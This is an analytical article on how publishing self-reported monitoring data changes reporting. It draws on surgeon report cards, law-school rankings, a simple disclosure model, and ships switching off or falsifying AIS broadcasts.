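# Reporting reactivity: how publishing monitoring data changes what its subjects report

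## What reporting reactivity is and how it can be measured

Reporting reactivity is a change in what people, firms or states report about themselves, or in whether they report at all, because the data are published. It can arise wherever a monitoring system relies on its subjects to supply the data. Ships broadcast their own positions, factories file their own emissions figures, and data-centre operators fill in forms about their electricity use. Proposed systems for tracking the computing power used for artificial intelligence would depend on similar cooperation. Often, the purpose of such systems is to publish data so that outsiders can compare the subjects, complain and take their business elsewhere. This gives the subjects a reason to care how their figures look.

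The subject of a data source is the person, firm or state that the source describes and that supplies or can influence its data. The publisher makes the data public, and may be a regulator, a research group, a company or a newspaper. The audience is whoever acts on the published data, such as rivals, buyers, neighbours, campaigners or hostile governments.

Subjects may change their conduct simply because a regulator measures them. This monitoring effect would occur even if the regulator never published the figures. The publicity effect is the further change caused by publishing them. Governments often start publishing data within a year or two of starting to collect them, so most studies measure the two effects together, and separating them takes effort.

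### Surgeon report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

The longest argument over reporting reactivity concerns coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon grafts a blood vessel around a blockage in one of the heart's arteries. In 1989, New York's health department began working to reduce deaths from the operation, and on December 5, 1990, *The New York Times* printed the bypass death rate of every hospital in the state that performed it. The department had not planned to name individual surgeons, but *Newsday* sued for their figures under the state's freedom of information law, won, and published them in December 1991 (Zhang 2011, *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*). Pennsylvania began publishing figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

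The published figure was a risk-adjusted mortality rate. Statisticians divide the observed death rate by the rate they would expect from the patients' recorded conditions, then multiply by the statewide average death rate. A hospital therefore need not look worse because it takes sicker patients. New York's adjustment uses roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, which the hospitals themselves report.

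Edward Hannan and colleagues, in a 1994 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, studied all 57,187 patients who had a bypass and no other major heart procedure in New York from 1989 through 1992. The raw death rate in hospital fell from 3.52% to 2.78% over that period, and the risk-adjusted rate fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. They attributed a significant part of the decline to the programme.

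The difference between those two falls comes entirely from the recorded conditions. The formula implies that the death rate expected from those conditions rose by about a third in three years. Either New York's surgeons were operating on much sicker people by 1992, or hospitals had become more thorough, perhaps more generous, in recording their patients' conditions. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld argued for the second explanation in a 1995 critique of the programme. Hospitals could have changed their recording without being dishonest, because a hospital that had never noted mild lung disease has a reason to note it once doing so improves its score. Hannan's group checked their adjustment and found that predicted and actual deaths agreed at each of ten levels of severity, but that test compares sicker patients with healthier ones and could miss a change in recording from one year to the next.

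Mortality was also falling in places that published nothing. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) examined Massachusetts, which had no statewide outcome reporting. Its raw death rate fell from 4.7% in 1990 to 3.5% in 1992 and 3.3% in 1994. Its risk-adjusted rate fell by 42% over the four years, about as much as New York's over three. A 1998 study by Eric Peterson, Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues at Duke University was more favorable to New York. According to *Publicizing bypass surgery outcomes has not prompted doctors to deny surgery*, published by AHRQ (the US government's agency for research on health care), they found that deaths within 30 days among New York's elderly bypass patients fell by 33% between 1987 and 1992, against 19% nationwide. If the national trend shows what would have happened anyway, it accounts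 for more than half of New York's improvement. The rest is a joint effect of monitoring and publicity, because the state collected data for nearly two years before anyone outside saw them.

The other half of the dispute is about patients whom surgeons turned away. In a 1996 survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Surveys record what doctors are willing to say about themselves. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for evidence of this selection in insurance claims. They compared changes from 1987 through 1994 among elderly patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance scheme, in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.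 They measured how ill patients were before surgery by their hospital spending, or days in hospital, over the previous year.

On that measure, the illness of bypass patients in the two report-card states fell by between 3.7% and 5.3% relative to the rest of the country. There was no such fall among heart-attack patients in general, who arrive as emergencies and whom surgeons cannot select. Bypass patients therefore appeared to be getting healthier in Medicare's records in roughly the same years that they appeared to be getting sicker in New York's own clinical records. The two sets of records are not strictly comparable, because the Medicare data cover only the elderly and combine New York with Pennsylvania, and the previous year's hospital bill is a crude guide to surgical risk. Still, the contradiction is hard to explain unless recording practices changed.

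The effects on patients are less certain. Dranove and colleagues estimated that a heart-attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, on a base of about 13%, and that all of the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sicker patients' chance of a bypass barely changed relative to all other states, but fell by nearly one point relative to only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. Their use of angioplasty, a less invasive way of reopening an artery, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points, on a base of 9.4%. That is a large increase for fairly small shifts in treatment, and Dranove and colleagues suppose that other changes in care, which they could not observe, contributed.

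Peterson's group found no sign that patients were leaving New York for surgery. The share of elderly New Yorkers who had their bypass out of state fell from 12.5% to 11.3% between 1987 and 1992. Yet Nowamagbe Omoigui and colleagues, who reviewed 9,442 bypass operations from 1989 through 1993 at the Cleveland Clinic, a large out-of-state centre, found that the 482 patients from New York were unusually high-risk. About 44% had already had open-heart surgery, compared with 21.5% of those from Ohio, and 5.2% died, compared with 2.9%. No such gap had existed among the clinic's American patients between 1980 and 1988. Both findings can be true if fewer people left New York but those who left were sicker. To that extent, the evidence that some surgeons became more selective seems solid, but estimates of how much harm this did rest mainly on one study of the programme's first few years.

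### Four responses to publication

Real improvement means that the activity behind the figure gets better. The best evidence for it in New York comes from Cutler, Huckman and Landrum's *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (2004), which compared hospitals in the state from 1991 to 1999, before and after the state first flagged a hospital as significantly worse than average. In the year after the flag, such a hospital lost about five of its roughly 50 bypass patients a month, and its risk-adjusted mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, a large drop from the pre-flag average of 3.82%. Some of the drop may be chance, because a hospital flagged partly for a bad year tends to look better later whatever it does. Heavier recording of patients' conditions would also lower the risk-adjusted rate. Zhang retells a more concrete case of change, in which a hospital's review found that its best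 surgeon's diary was full of routine operations while two surgeons with little training in adult heart surgery handled the emergencies. The hospital hired someone to take over part of the routine work and stopped the two from doing bypasses.

Gaming means improving the published figure without improving what it is meant to measure. Recording more risk factors for the same patients is gaming, and so is refusing patients whose risk of death the adjustment doesn't fully account for. Refusal is more troubling because the figure is still accurate for every patient it covers. Dranove and colleagues explain why surgeons may refuse patients even when the adjustment is good. A surgeon who examines a patient learns things that the forms don't record, such as how severe the patient's diabetes is. Weak surgeons also have a reason to prefer easy cases, where their results are similar to those of strong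 surgeons. And surgeons who perform few operations may fear one unlucky death more than they value one lucky survival.

Bunching is an unusual cluster of reported values just on the favorable side of a threshold, as when short sellers keep a position slightly smaller than the size at which they must disclose it. It is a sign of gaming, or of real effort that stops once values are on that side. Bunching is useful to investigators because the underlying activity would not normally produce it.

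Selective disclosure is reporting some items and withholding others depending on how they will look. New York's surgeons could not do this because the law required them to report, but surgeons elsewhere could. When *Consumer Reports* published ratings of surgical groups from a registry that the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, the specialty's professional body, had kept for 21 years, each group could decide whether to appear. About 20% agreed, according to Physicians Practice's *Consumer Reports Report Card Opening Floodgates*, which called even that share something of a breakthrough.

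Withdrawal means ceasing to report, which reduces coverage. Coverage is the share of its intended subjects that a source actually describes, counted by number or by volume. New York's report card named only surgeons with at least 200 bypasses in the three years it covered, as Zhang notes, so a surgeon could drop off it by operating less or by giving up the operation. According to *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (2006), surgeons with the highest patient mortality were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each release. The medical news site MDedge put the figures at 20% of surgeons in the worst quarter and 5% of the rest. Their leaving may benefit patients, unless the surgeons moved and kept operating elsewhere. Researchers traced 25 of those who had stopped and found nine still performing bypasses in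 other states. MDedge reported that ten of the 18 who answered a survey said the report card had not influenced them.

The four responses can occur together and push the published figure the same way. New York's published death rate would fall if surgeons improved, coded more diligently, or declined the worst cases, or if the worst surgeons moved to another state.

### How numbers act on the people they describe

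The term reactivity entered this subject largely through "Rankings and Reactivity", a 2007 article by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. They used it to describe how people change their behaviour because someone evaluates, observes or measures them. They studied the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*'s rankings of American law schools and identified two mechanisms of reactivity.

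One mechanism of reactivity is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a published judgement changes behaviour so that the judgement comes true. Suppose that a ranking puts one law school slightly above another, largely by chance. Strong applicants choose the higher school, their test scores enter next year's ranking, and the gap widens. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), an interview about this work, Espeland describes an odd reversal of power. Deans tried to resist the rankings and failed because applicants, who have the least power in the system, were using them to choose schools.

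The other mechanism is commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into amounts of one common measure. *U.S. News* applied a single formula to every law school, including schools set up to train public-service lawyers. Commensuration discards information, and it also places every school at an exact distance from every other, so a school can fall behind without changing if other schools change. Espeland and Sauder recorded administrators moving money and staff towards whatever the formula counted, redefining jobs around it, and looking for ways to make the inputs look better. Associate deans told them of colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low.

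Commensuration applies easily to surgery, because a risk-adjusted rate puts every surgeon on one scale. The self-fulfilling prophecy applies less well. Under it, a hospital with a bad mark should lose patients, then skill and money, and get worse. Cutler and colleagues did find that flagged hospitals lost patients, mostly the healthier ones, but those hospitals' measured results improved. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* found no link between performance and later market share. Whether a published figure starts a downward spiral depends on how hard its audience pushes back, which varies.

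Espeland now thinks the 2007 account underplays how numbers help produce what they measure. Sauder asks what happens once a ranking is old. Some of the deans they interviewed remembered life before the ranking, but he suspects that newer deans simply accept it as part of the job. A study of the first years after publication, like that of Dranove and colleagues, may therefore capture a reaction that later fades or becomes routine.

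### An illustrative model of reporting and silence

A small model shows how the same pressure can both distort reports and end them. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A subject has a true value x, say its annual emissions, and reports a figure r. Reporting costs it

a·r + m(r − x)².

The first term is the harm from a high figure, and a is the harm per unit. Publication raises a, because neighbours and buyers see the figure. The second term is the expected loss from reporting a false figure, through audits, penalties or guilt. It grows with the square of the difference between the reported and true figures, and m sets how steeply. The subject can instead withhold its report and incur a fixed loss W, perhaps a fine.

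To find the best report, set the derivative of the cost with respect to r to zero: a + 2m(r − x) = 0. That gives

r = x − a/(2m).

Every subject that reports shades its figure down by the same amount, and shades more when publicity is harsh or checking is weak. Putting this r back into the cost gives a·x − a²/(4m). The subject withholds when that exceeds W, which is to say when

x > W/a + a/(4m).

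Now take ten sites whose true values run from 1 to 10, so that the true total is 55, and let m = 1.

| Arrangement | a | W | Shading per site | Sites that report | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 0.5 | 10 | 0.25 | 10 | 52.5 |
| Public | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Public, with silence twice as costly | 2 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 45 |

With confidential data, a site stays silent only if its true value is above 20.125. All ten sites are far below that, so they all report, but their reports total 2.5 less than the true values. This shortfall is the monitoring effect. With public data, the cut-off drops to 5.5, so sites 1 to 5 report 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other five report nothing. The publicity effect is the further drop of 42.5 in the reported total, of which 38.75 comes from the sites that went silent.

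The largest sites stop reporting first. If a rises gradually from 0.5, site 10 stops when a passes about 1.03 and site 9 when it passes about 1.15. Coverage is therefore higher by number of sites than by volume. Half the sites still report under publication, but they account for only 15 of the true 55 units, or 27%. Taken at face value, the sum of the published figures would show an 81% fall in a year when the true total had not changed.

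As the table's last row shows, a heavier penalty for silence gets every subject to report again, though they still shade their figures. Stricter auditing (a higher m) reduces the shading but also lowers the cut-off, so a subject at the margin that would have filed a flattering figure may not report at all.

The model leaves out real improvement because x never changes, and a serious analysis of emissions would have to let x change. It also has no bunching, because the harm rises smoothly with r and there is no threshold for subjects to stay under. It treats W as fixed, but in practice the harm from silence depends on how the audience interprets it.

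### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that silence should not last among sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it if they choose. Buyers assume that a silent seller's quality is about the average of all the silent sellers, so any seller better than that average gains by disclosing. Once those sellers disclose, the average of the rest falls, and the next-best sellers have the same reason to disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller is silent and buyers can identify it by its silence.

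High values are bad news in the ten-site example, so the order is reversed and the silent sites with the lowest values report first. Sites 6 to 10 start out silent. Their true average is 8, and an audience that understood this would treat each of them as an 8. The penalty for silence would then be 2 × 8 = 16 rather than 10, the cut-off would rise to 8.5, and sites 6, 7 and 8 would report. The remaining two sites average 9.5, which raises the penalty to 19 and the cut-off to exactly 10. Site 9 then reports and site 10 gains nothing by staying silent, so a sceptical audience has the same effect as doubling the fine.

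The argument holds only under several conditions. Disclosure must cost little and must not reveal something else of value, such as a trade secret. The audience must know that the subject has the information, because a site without a meter may report nothing simply because it has no data. The audience must also be able to trust what the subject does disclose. The argument is harder to apply to subjects with several audiences. A firm may want to look large to investors and small to its regulator, so its silence has no single correct interpretation. Several of these doubts apply to blank fields in European data-centre forms.

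The audience must also draw the inference, and people often do not. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory in "Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?". One player saw a secret number and could either show it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accuracy, while first players earned more when the guess was high. In theory, all first players except those with the lowest number should show theirs. In the experiment, players with high numbers showed them, but players with low numbers often stayed silent. Silence earned them more because guessers were not suspicious enough and guessed too high. The silent players mostly predicted this correctly. Repeated feedback about the true numbers made guessers warier, but the audience for an annual emissions table seldom gets such feedback.

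The *Consumer Reports* case fits the laboratory results better than the theory. Four in five surgical groups in the registry stayed out of the ratings, too many for a patient to reasonably conclude that all of them were bad. When withholding is that common, it carries little stigma, so subjects who see their peers withhold have less to fear from doing the same.

### Isolating the publicity effect

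Reactivity is easiest to isolate when the publication rule changes but data collection does not. The *Newsday* lawsuit was nearly ideal because the state already held the surgeons' figures, a court decided that the public could have them, and the health department had not planned for their release. Zhang used the episode to study which surgeons within a hospital treated the riskiest patients among those who came through the emergency department after a heart attack. Publishing hospital figures ought to encourage hospitals to match hard cases with their best surgeons, but publishing surgeons' figures gives those surgeons a reason to object. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, which Zhang treats as one area, this matching rose after the hospital figures came out and weakened after the surgeons' figures did. There was no effect across the state as a whole, so the pattern in this one area deserves some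 caution, although Zhang links it to the fierce competition between hospitals there.

Timing is the usual weakness of this design. Subjects who expect publication may adjust before the date, and the effect may build slowly after it. Dranove and colleagues did not know whether to date New York's programme from 1991, when the hospital figures had appeared, or from 1993, when the surgeons' figures had, so they ran their estimates both ways. Hannan's comparison of 1989 with 1992 cannot isolate the effect of publication, because it starts in the first year of data collection, when surgeons learned that the state was collecting data, rather than just before publication.

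Another way to measure reactivity is to run a public tier and a confidential tier side by side. Both groups file the same form and face the same checks, but the publisher releases only one group's figures. If the groups were alike to begin with, any difference that develops between them is the effect of publicity. The comparison fails if subjects volunteer for the public tier. The surgical groups that agreed to appear in *Consumer Reports* presumably had better results than those that refused, so a gap between the two would reflect who volunteered as much as the effect of publication. Assigning subjects to tiers at random would solve this problem. Assigning them by a rule they cannot influence, such as region, would also work, though less perfectly.

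Heart surgery allows a rough comparison by region. New York published results, surgeons in northern New England compared theirs privately, and Massachusetts had no statewide programme of either kind. Ghali and colleagues found comparable falls in mortality in all three. Taken at face value, this suggests that neither publication nor monitoring had much effect on the average death rate. The review *Cardiac surgery report cards* is more cautious, and holds that nobody can tell whether improvement in the report-card states came from disclosure or from hospitals' internal quality programmes. According to AHRQ's *Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality*, Rachel Werner and David Asch suggested in 2005 that officials could give results only to the doctors concerned, which might improve care without giving doctors a motive to avoid risky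 patients.

A confidential tier works as a comparison only if its subjects believe it will stay confidential. New York's surgeons had some reason to expect confidentiality in 1990, but a newspaper published their names a year later. Subjects who remember such an episode may distort their confidential reports too, which would make the measured effect of publicity too small.

Both designs show that reports changed. Finding out whether the activity also changed requires an independent measurement of it that the subject cannot easily alter, such as satellite imagery or grid-meter data. If the reported and independent figures both fall, the improvement is probably real. If only the reported figure falls, subjects are manipulating their reports, or those still reporting are unrepresentative. Independent measurement can also cover subjects who withhold reports, which analysis of the reports alone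 cannot do. It does not by itself separate the effect of publicity from that of monitoring, so it works best alongside a change in the rule or a second tier.

Dranove and colleagues combined the two, using Medicare claims as the independent measure and other states as the comparison. Hospitals write the bills and so could influence the claims, but a patient's hospital spending in the year before surgery was already on file when the surgeon decided whether to operate. More importantly, the researchers followed everyone over 65 who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, while earlier studies had followed only bypass patients, whom surgeons select. When the researchers applied the older method to bypass patients alone, they too found that report cards cut deaths within a year by about one percentage point, but deaths did not fall in the full group of heart-attack patients.

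## Ships and aircraft that broadcast their positions

Ships broadcast their positions by radio to anyone within range, and since 2004 companies have collected these messages and put them on the web. The reports are never confidential, unlike the surgical records that New York's hospitals sent to a health department, which could have kept them private. There is therefore plenty of evidence about how ships behave when strangers can watch them, but hardly any about how the same ships behaved before.

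### How a safety device became a public map

The Automatic Identification System, or AIS, is a radio set that ships carry to avoid collisions. Every few seconds while the ship is moving, it broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed, and equipment on nearby vessels plots them. In fog, an officer can see the name and heading of a ship that radar would show only as an unnamed echo. The position comes from satellite navigation, but the crew types in some of the other fields, including the destination. The messages are unencrypted so that other ships can read them.

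The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a rule in 2000 requiring larger ships to carry AIS. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, the rule covers ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and upwards on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. It took full effect on 31 December 2004. Most fishing vessels are exempt, though some countries require their own fleets to carry AIS and many boats have fitted it voluntarily.

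A receiver at sea level picks up broadcasts from ships about 20 nautical miles away. Companies extended this coverage by linking receivers along the coast, and later by using satellites. The Maritime Executive's *Automatic Identification System (AIS) Presents Problems of Security* reported in June 2004, before the AIS carriage rule had fully taken effect, that a British and Dutch venture was already showing ships' details online. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' body, feared that attackers would use the site to pick targets. According to Riviera's *AIS shortcomings and the tracking alternatives*, operators also complained that publication compromised their commercial contracts.

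In December 2004 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee condemned the "regrettable publication" of AIS data on the web. It urged governments, subject to their national laws, to discourage those who supplied data for that purpose, but the websites multiplied. Professional Mariner's *Shut down unrestricted public Internet access to AIS data* cited a survey in which 77% of responding shipmasters worried about AIS's effect on their ships' security. It also said that pirates had reportedly used the data in hijackings, including that of the supertanker *Sirius Star*.

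IMO guidelines from November 2003 let a shipmaster switch off AIS if broadcasting might compromise the ship's safety or security.

### Tankers going dark in the Strait of Hormuz

A ship that has switched off its AIS is called "dark". During 2026 most tankers passing through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, went dark. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the strait before that year's war, and attacks on merchant ships there have continued since March. Cyprus Mail's *More than half of Hormuz tanker routes remain a mystery* (2026) reported that, according to the data firm Lloyd's List Intelligence, the share of tanker crossings without AIS rose from 42% to 55% to nearly 70% over a few weeks ending on 19 July. Another firm, Signal Group, counted 102 tanker crossings from 14 July to early August, of which 62% were dark. The share was 79% for crude oil carriers and 50% for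 tankers carrying refined products. *Great Hormuz escape* (Stephen, 2026) put the dark share of traffic at 80% by late August.

Ships evading sanctions account for some of this. Signal Group linked 56% of the crossings to sanctioned fleets, opaque owners or the "ghost fleet" of tankers that carry illicit oil. But state oil companies with no sanctions to evade also turned off their tankers' AIS. MarineLink's *Gulf Oil Producers Build Tanker Fleet as Security Risks Mount Around Hormuz* described a fleet of nearly 230 tankers that Gulf producers own, charter or control, many of which run without AIS. Windward, the maritime intelligence firm behind the figures, attributes this to fear of attack.

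A comparison with another dangerous strait supports that explanation. In the week of 2 to 8 November, the tracking firm Kpler recorded 301 crossings of Bab el-Mandeb, at the southern end of the Red Sea, and only 28 (9%) were dark. The same websites and guidelines cover both straits, but Bab el-Mandeb had no new attacks, while Hormuz had two confirmed attacks that week and six the week before, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Στενά του Ορμούζ* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of Kpler's data.

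Because so many ships don't broadcast, the public count is far too low. Kpler found 139 crossings of Hormuz that week, a figure it expected to revise upwards, and could not establish the route of two-thirds of them. Gulf News' *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'* reported that UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British office that monitors threats to merchant ships, counted 325 in its weekly report of about the same date and also thought that traffic was probably undercounted. Preliminary estimates cited by Windward put crude exports from the Gulf, excluding Iran's, at about 11 million barrels a day in October, three-quarters of the pre-war level and up from 1.56 million in May. Counting only the visible ships would have missed much of that recovery.

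Satellite images, which don't depend on what ships report, fill some of the gap. MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* listed 47 tankers linked to Iran in the Gulf, of which 22 were dark. Automated searches of satellite images from 18 September to 1 November found no dark tanker loading at Kharg Island, Iran's main export terminal. Iran may have stopped loading there, but a tanker could also have loaded between satellite passes, and a crew that knows the satellites' timetable can do this deliberately.

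### False positions and messages for an audience

Crews can also mislead trackers by transmitting false data. According to Hindustan Times' *The U.S. is hunting the shadow fleet*, some crews of tankers carrying Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil falsify AIS transmissions to invent ghost ships, so that the real ship can work elsewhere. Kpler estimates that these fleets carried 6% to 7% of the world's crude oil in 2025. False data seem much rarer among fishing boats. Kroodsma, Bantock and colleagues estimate in *Tenfold increase in public vessel tracking supports science, management and policy* that about 1% of the fleet fakes or shares identity numbers, and that fewer than one vessel in 10,000 deliberately broadcasts a false position. In 2024 the IMO adopted revised technical standards that make a ship's identity harder to tamper with (IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, 2025),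 but they do not prevent a master from turning the set off.

In November 2023 the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea that they said had links to Israel. Some crews responded by describing themselves in the destination field of their broadcasts. gCaptain listed five such ships. One, the *Eva Global*, gave its destination as "20 CHINESE CREW". Another kept the code for the Chinese port of Qingdao and added "ALL CHINESE".

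A Houthi leader, Muhammad Ali al-Houthi, urged ships to broadcast that they had no relationship to Israel and said that those that did would be safe (Lloyd's List, *Houthi leader tells ships to deny Israel links on AIS*). Such messages became more common again in July 2025, when the Houthis sank two ships in a week after months of calm. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that crews were announcing armed guards or Chinese management, and that one message read "All Crew Muslim".

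This is the clearest case of reporting reactivity in ships' use of AIS. No port authority or approaching ship needs to know a crew's religion, and the crews typed it only because a hostile audience was reading. It is doubtful that the messages protected anyone. Maritime security sources told reporters that Houthi intelligence went much deeper than AIS profiles, according to The Express Tribune, and other ships in the fleets of both sunken vessels had called at Israeli ports in the past year. The messages were also easy to send and the Houthis could not check them at sea, so a ship with Israeli links could type the same words as one without. Meanwhile, port planners and traders who used the field to see where a ship was going lost that information.

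### Fishing boats that switch off

Tankers in a war zone have an obvious reason to stop broadcasting their positions, but fishing boats may do so for several reasons. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish between these in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*. Their data came from Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that maps fishing from AIS signals, and included 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019.

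Their main difficulty was that most gaps in AIS data have innocent causes. Signals interfere with one another in crowded waters, satellites pass out of view, and a boat leaving the range of shore stations may enter an area with poor satellite coverage. The researchers therefore discarded gaps that were shorter than 12 hours, within 50 nautical miles of the coast, or in areas where satellites normally received ten or fewer positions a day from each vessel. They kept a remaining gap only if at least 14 positions had been received in the 12 hours before it. If a boat's signal had been received regularly and then stopped for 12 hours or more, the crew had probably switched off its AIS.

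To choose this rule, the researchers tested many versions against gaps that exactEarth, a satellite company, had labelled as deliberate or not. According to those labels, 86% of the gaps that the chosen rule flagged were deliberate. They preferred missing cases to making false accusations, and their reported scores imply that the rule caught only about half of the deliberate gaps in the test.

It flagged 55,368 cases of vessels switching off their transponders, involving vessels from 101 countries. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in those waters switched off at least once, and the gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the fleet's time at sea. The higher figure, the one press coverage repeated, counts every gap at its full length. The lower one caps each gap at two weeks, since nobody can say where a boat went during a longer absence. About half of the nearly five million hidden hours in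 the higher figure therefore come from the time beyond two weeks in very long gaps, some of which might be boats in port or with broken equipment.

To infer why boats switched off their transponders, Welch and colleagues divided the sea into small squares. They trained boosted regression trees, a machine-learning method that combines many simple decision rules, to distinguish squares where boats had switched off from squares where boats had fished with their transponders on. The model could use eight features of each square, including the distance to shore, past pirate attacks, the richness of the fishing ground, and how long refrigerated cargo ships had loitered there. These ships collect catches at sea, which saves fishing boats a trip to port but can also disguise illegally caught fish.

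| Type of fishing | Share of time hidden | Strongest predictor of switching off | Motive it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna purse seines (nets that encircle a school) | 10.7–20.6% | Nearness to pirate attacks | Hiding from pirates |
| Squid jigging (lines with lures) | 5.0–7.2% | Loitering cargo ships | Hiding transfers of catch |
| Trawling | 3.5–5.0% | Chlorophyll, a sign of rich waters | Hiding good grounds from rivals |
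| Drifting longlines | 2.0–4.6% | Distance to shore, with a peak near 200 nautical miles | Possible fishing across a national boundary |

Countries control fishing out to 200 nautical miles from their coasts, so the peak in gaps at that distance matters. Over 96% of the gaps next to such a boundary were beside another country's waters, and nearly half were beside Argentina's. The *Oyang 77* switched off its broadcast nine times near Argentina's boundary before the country's coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing illegally in Argentine waters.

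Yet the predictors describe places, so the crews' reasons remain a guess. Trawlers that switch off AIS over rich fishing grounds may be hiding the grounds from rivals or hiding the damage they do there. Suspicion can also be wrong, as it was when a boat turned off its main AIS but forgot, or did not bother, to turn off a second transmitter attached to its fishing gear. The second transmitter revealed a meeting with a refrigerated cargo ship, but both vessels had permission for the transfer.

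### What radar finds

A boat that never carries AIS has no transmission gaps to analyse, so finding it requires an independent measurement. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used radar images that two European satellites took from 2017 to 2021. Radar works at night and through cloud, and a steel hull reflects it whether or not the crew is transmitting. The images covered about 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, but that area contains over three-quarters of industrial activity at sea.

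Software picked out unusually bright spots in the images, and a neural network then rejected false detections and estimated each vessel's length. The researchers compared the 23 million vessels they found with 53 billion AIS positions. Ships rarely broadcast at the exact second an image is taken, so the researchers calculated where each broadcasting ship had probably been when the satellite passed and looked there for a vessel of the right length. They also estimated that ships with AIS should appear in the images 17 million times, and adjusted how strict the matching was to produce that many matches.

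Paolo and colleagues found that 72% to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, as were 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels. The ranges reflect different assumptions about the mix of fishing and other vessels. Another neural network, trained on vessels that do broadcast, classified the vessels by their length and surroundings. The researchers accept that it may mislabel boats in regions such as Southeast Asia, where hardly any are publicly tracked. Their radar also misses most boats under 15 metres long, so the true number of untracked vessels is probably higher.

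These losses of coverage are uneven enough to distort comparisons between regions. In the Mediterranean, European countries' waters appear to have more than ten times as much fishing as African countries' waters when measured by AIS alone, but radar shows a fairly even balance. Europe and Asia look comparable on the AIS map, but Asia has 70% of the fishing vessels that radar detected.

Most of the fishing boats in the radar study probably had no duty to carry AIS, and some of the rest were transmitting without being received, so the three-quarters figure is not the share of boats in hiding. Welch's 6% covers only the time that vessels with AIS spent switched off. Most of Asia's untracked transport and energy ships were in areas with poor satellite reception, so the 21% to 30% is better read as an upper limit on concealment. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the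 northeast Pacific* attributed only 11% to 16% of the hidden fishing activity in that region to deliberate switching off, and most of the remainder to technical causes. The share of fishing done without AIS also varies considerably across the open ocean. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vessels without AIS did about 35% of the longline fishing north of Madagascar in late 2019, and 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

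### Does publication cause the silence?

Ships clearly stop broadcasting because of who might be listening, but whether the websites that publish their positions cause this is harder to establish. A before-and-after test would need a period in which ships had to carry AIS and nobody published the signals. There was almost no such period, because the first site was running before the carriage rule took full effect. Fishing data have the same problem, since Global Fishing Watch launched its public map in 2016 and Welch's data begin in 2017.

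The limited trend data do not suggest that publishing positions steadily drives boats to stop broadcasting. Kroodsma and colleagues report that public tracking of fishing vessels has grown about tenfold since 2012, while deliberate switching off beyond 50 nautical miles from shore has declined overall, though it is rising in some fleets. The growth is weak evidence that vessels are more willing to broadcast, because new legal requirements produced much of it, notably in South Korea and Indonesia, and a jump in 2022 came from better reception in crowded Asian waters.

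Pirates and rival skippers can also pick up a ship's broadcasts from 20 miles away with their own receivers, so some boats would have switched off to avoid them even if the IMO had succeeded in keeping the data off the web in 2004. Websites let them track ships from much farther away and look up past positions. A pirate can choose a target days in advance, and a skipper can see where a competitor fished last season.

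The best available comparison is with vessel monitoring systems (VMS), which many of the same boats carry and whose data are confidential. Governments use VMS to track the fishing boats they license. The systems send encrypted positions to the authorities by satellite, and a boat cannot legally switch them off. Switching off AIS is generally not an offence in itself, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*. American trawlers off Alaska carry both. They work in one of the most closely managed fisheries in the world, and US officials see them through VMS even when their AIS is off. They still switch off AIS often enough for the area to be one of Welch's four hot spots. In UC Santa Cruz's *Global analysis shows where fishing vessels turn off their identification devices*, Welch said they were probably hiding from competitors.

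Alaska comes close to having a public and a confidential tier, since each trawler broadcasts its position publicly on AIS and reports it confidentially to the regulator through VMS. The trawlers have no reason to hide from a regulator that can already see them, so when they switch off AIS they are responding to publicity rather than monitoring. The size of this effect is unclear because the two systems also carry different penalties, and boats might switch off VMS too if the law let them. The comparison also can't separate the effect of rivals who see positions on a website from that of rivals who pick up the broadcasts on a nearby boat.

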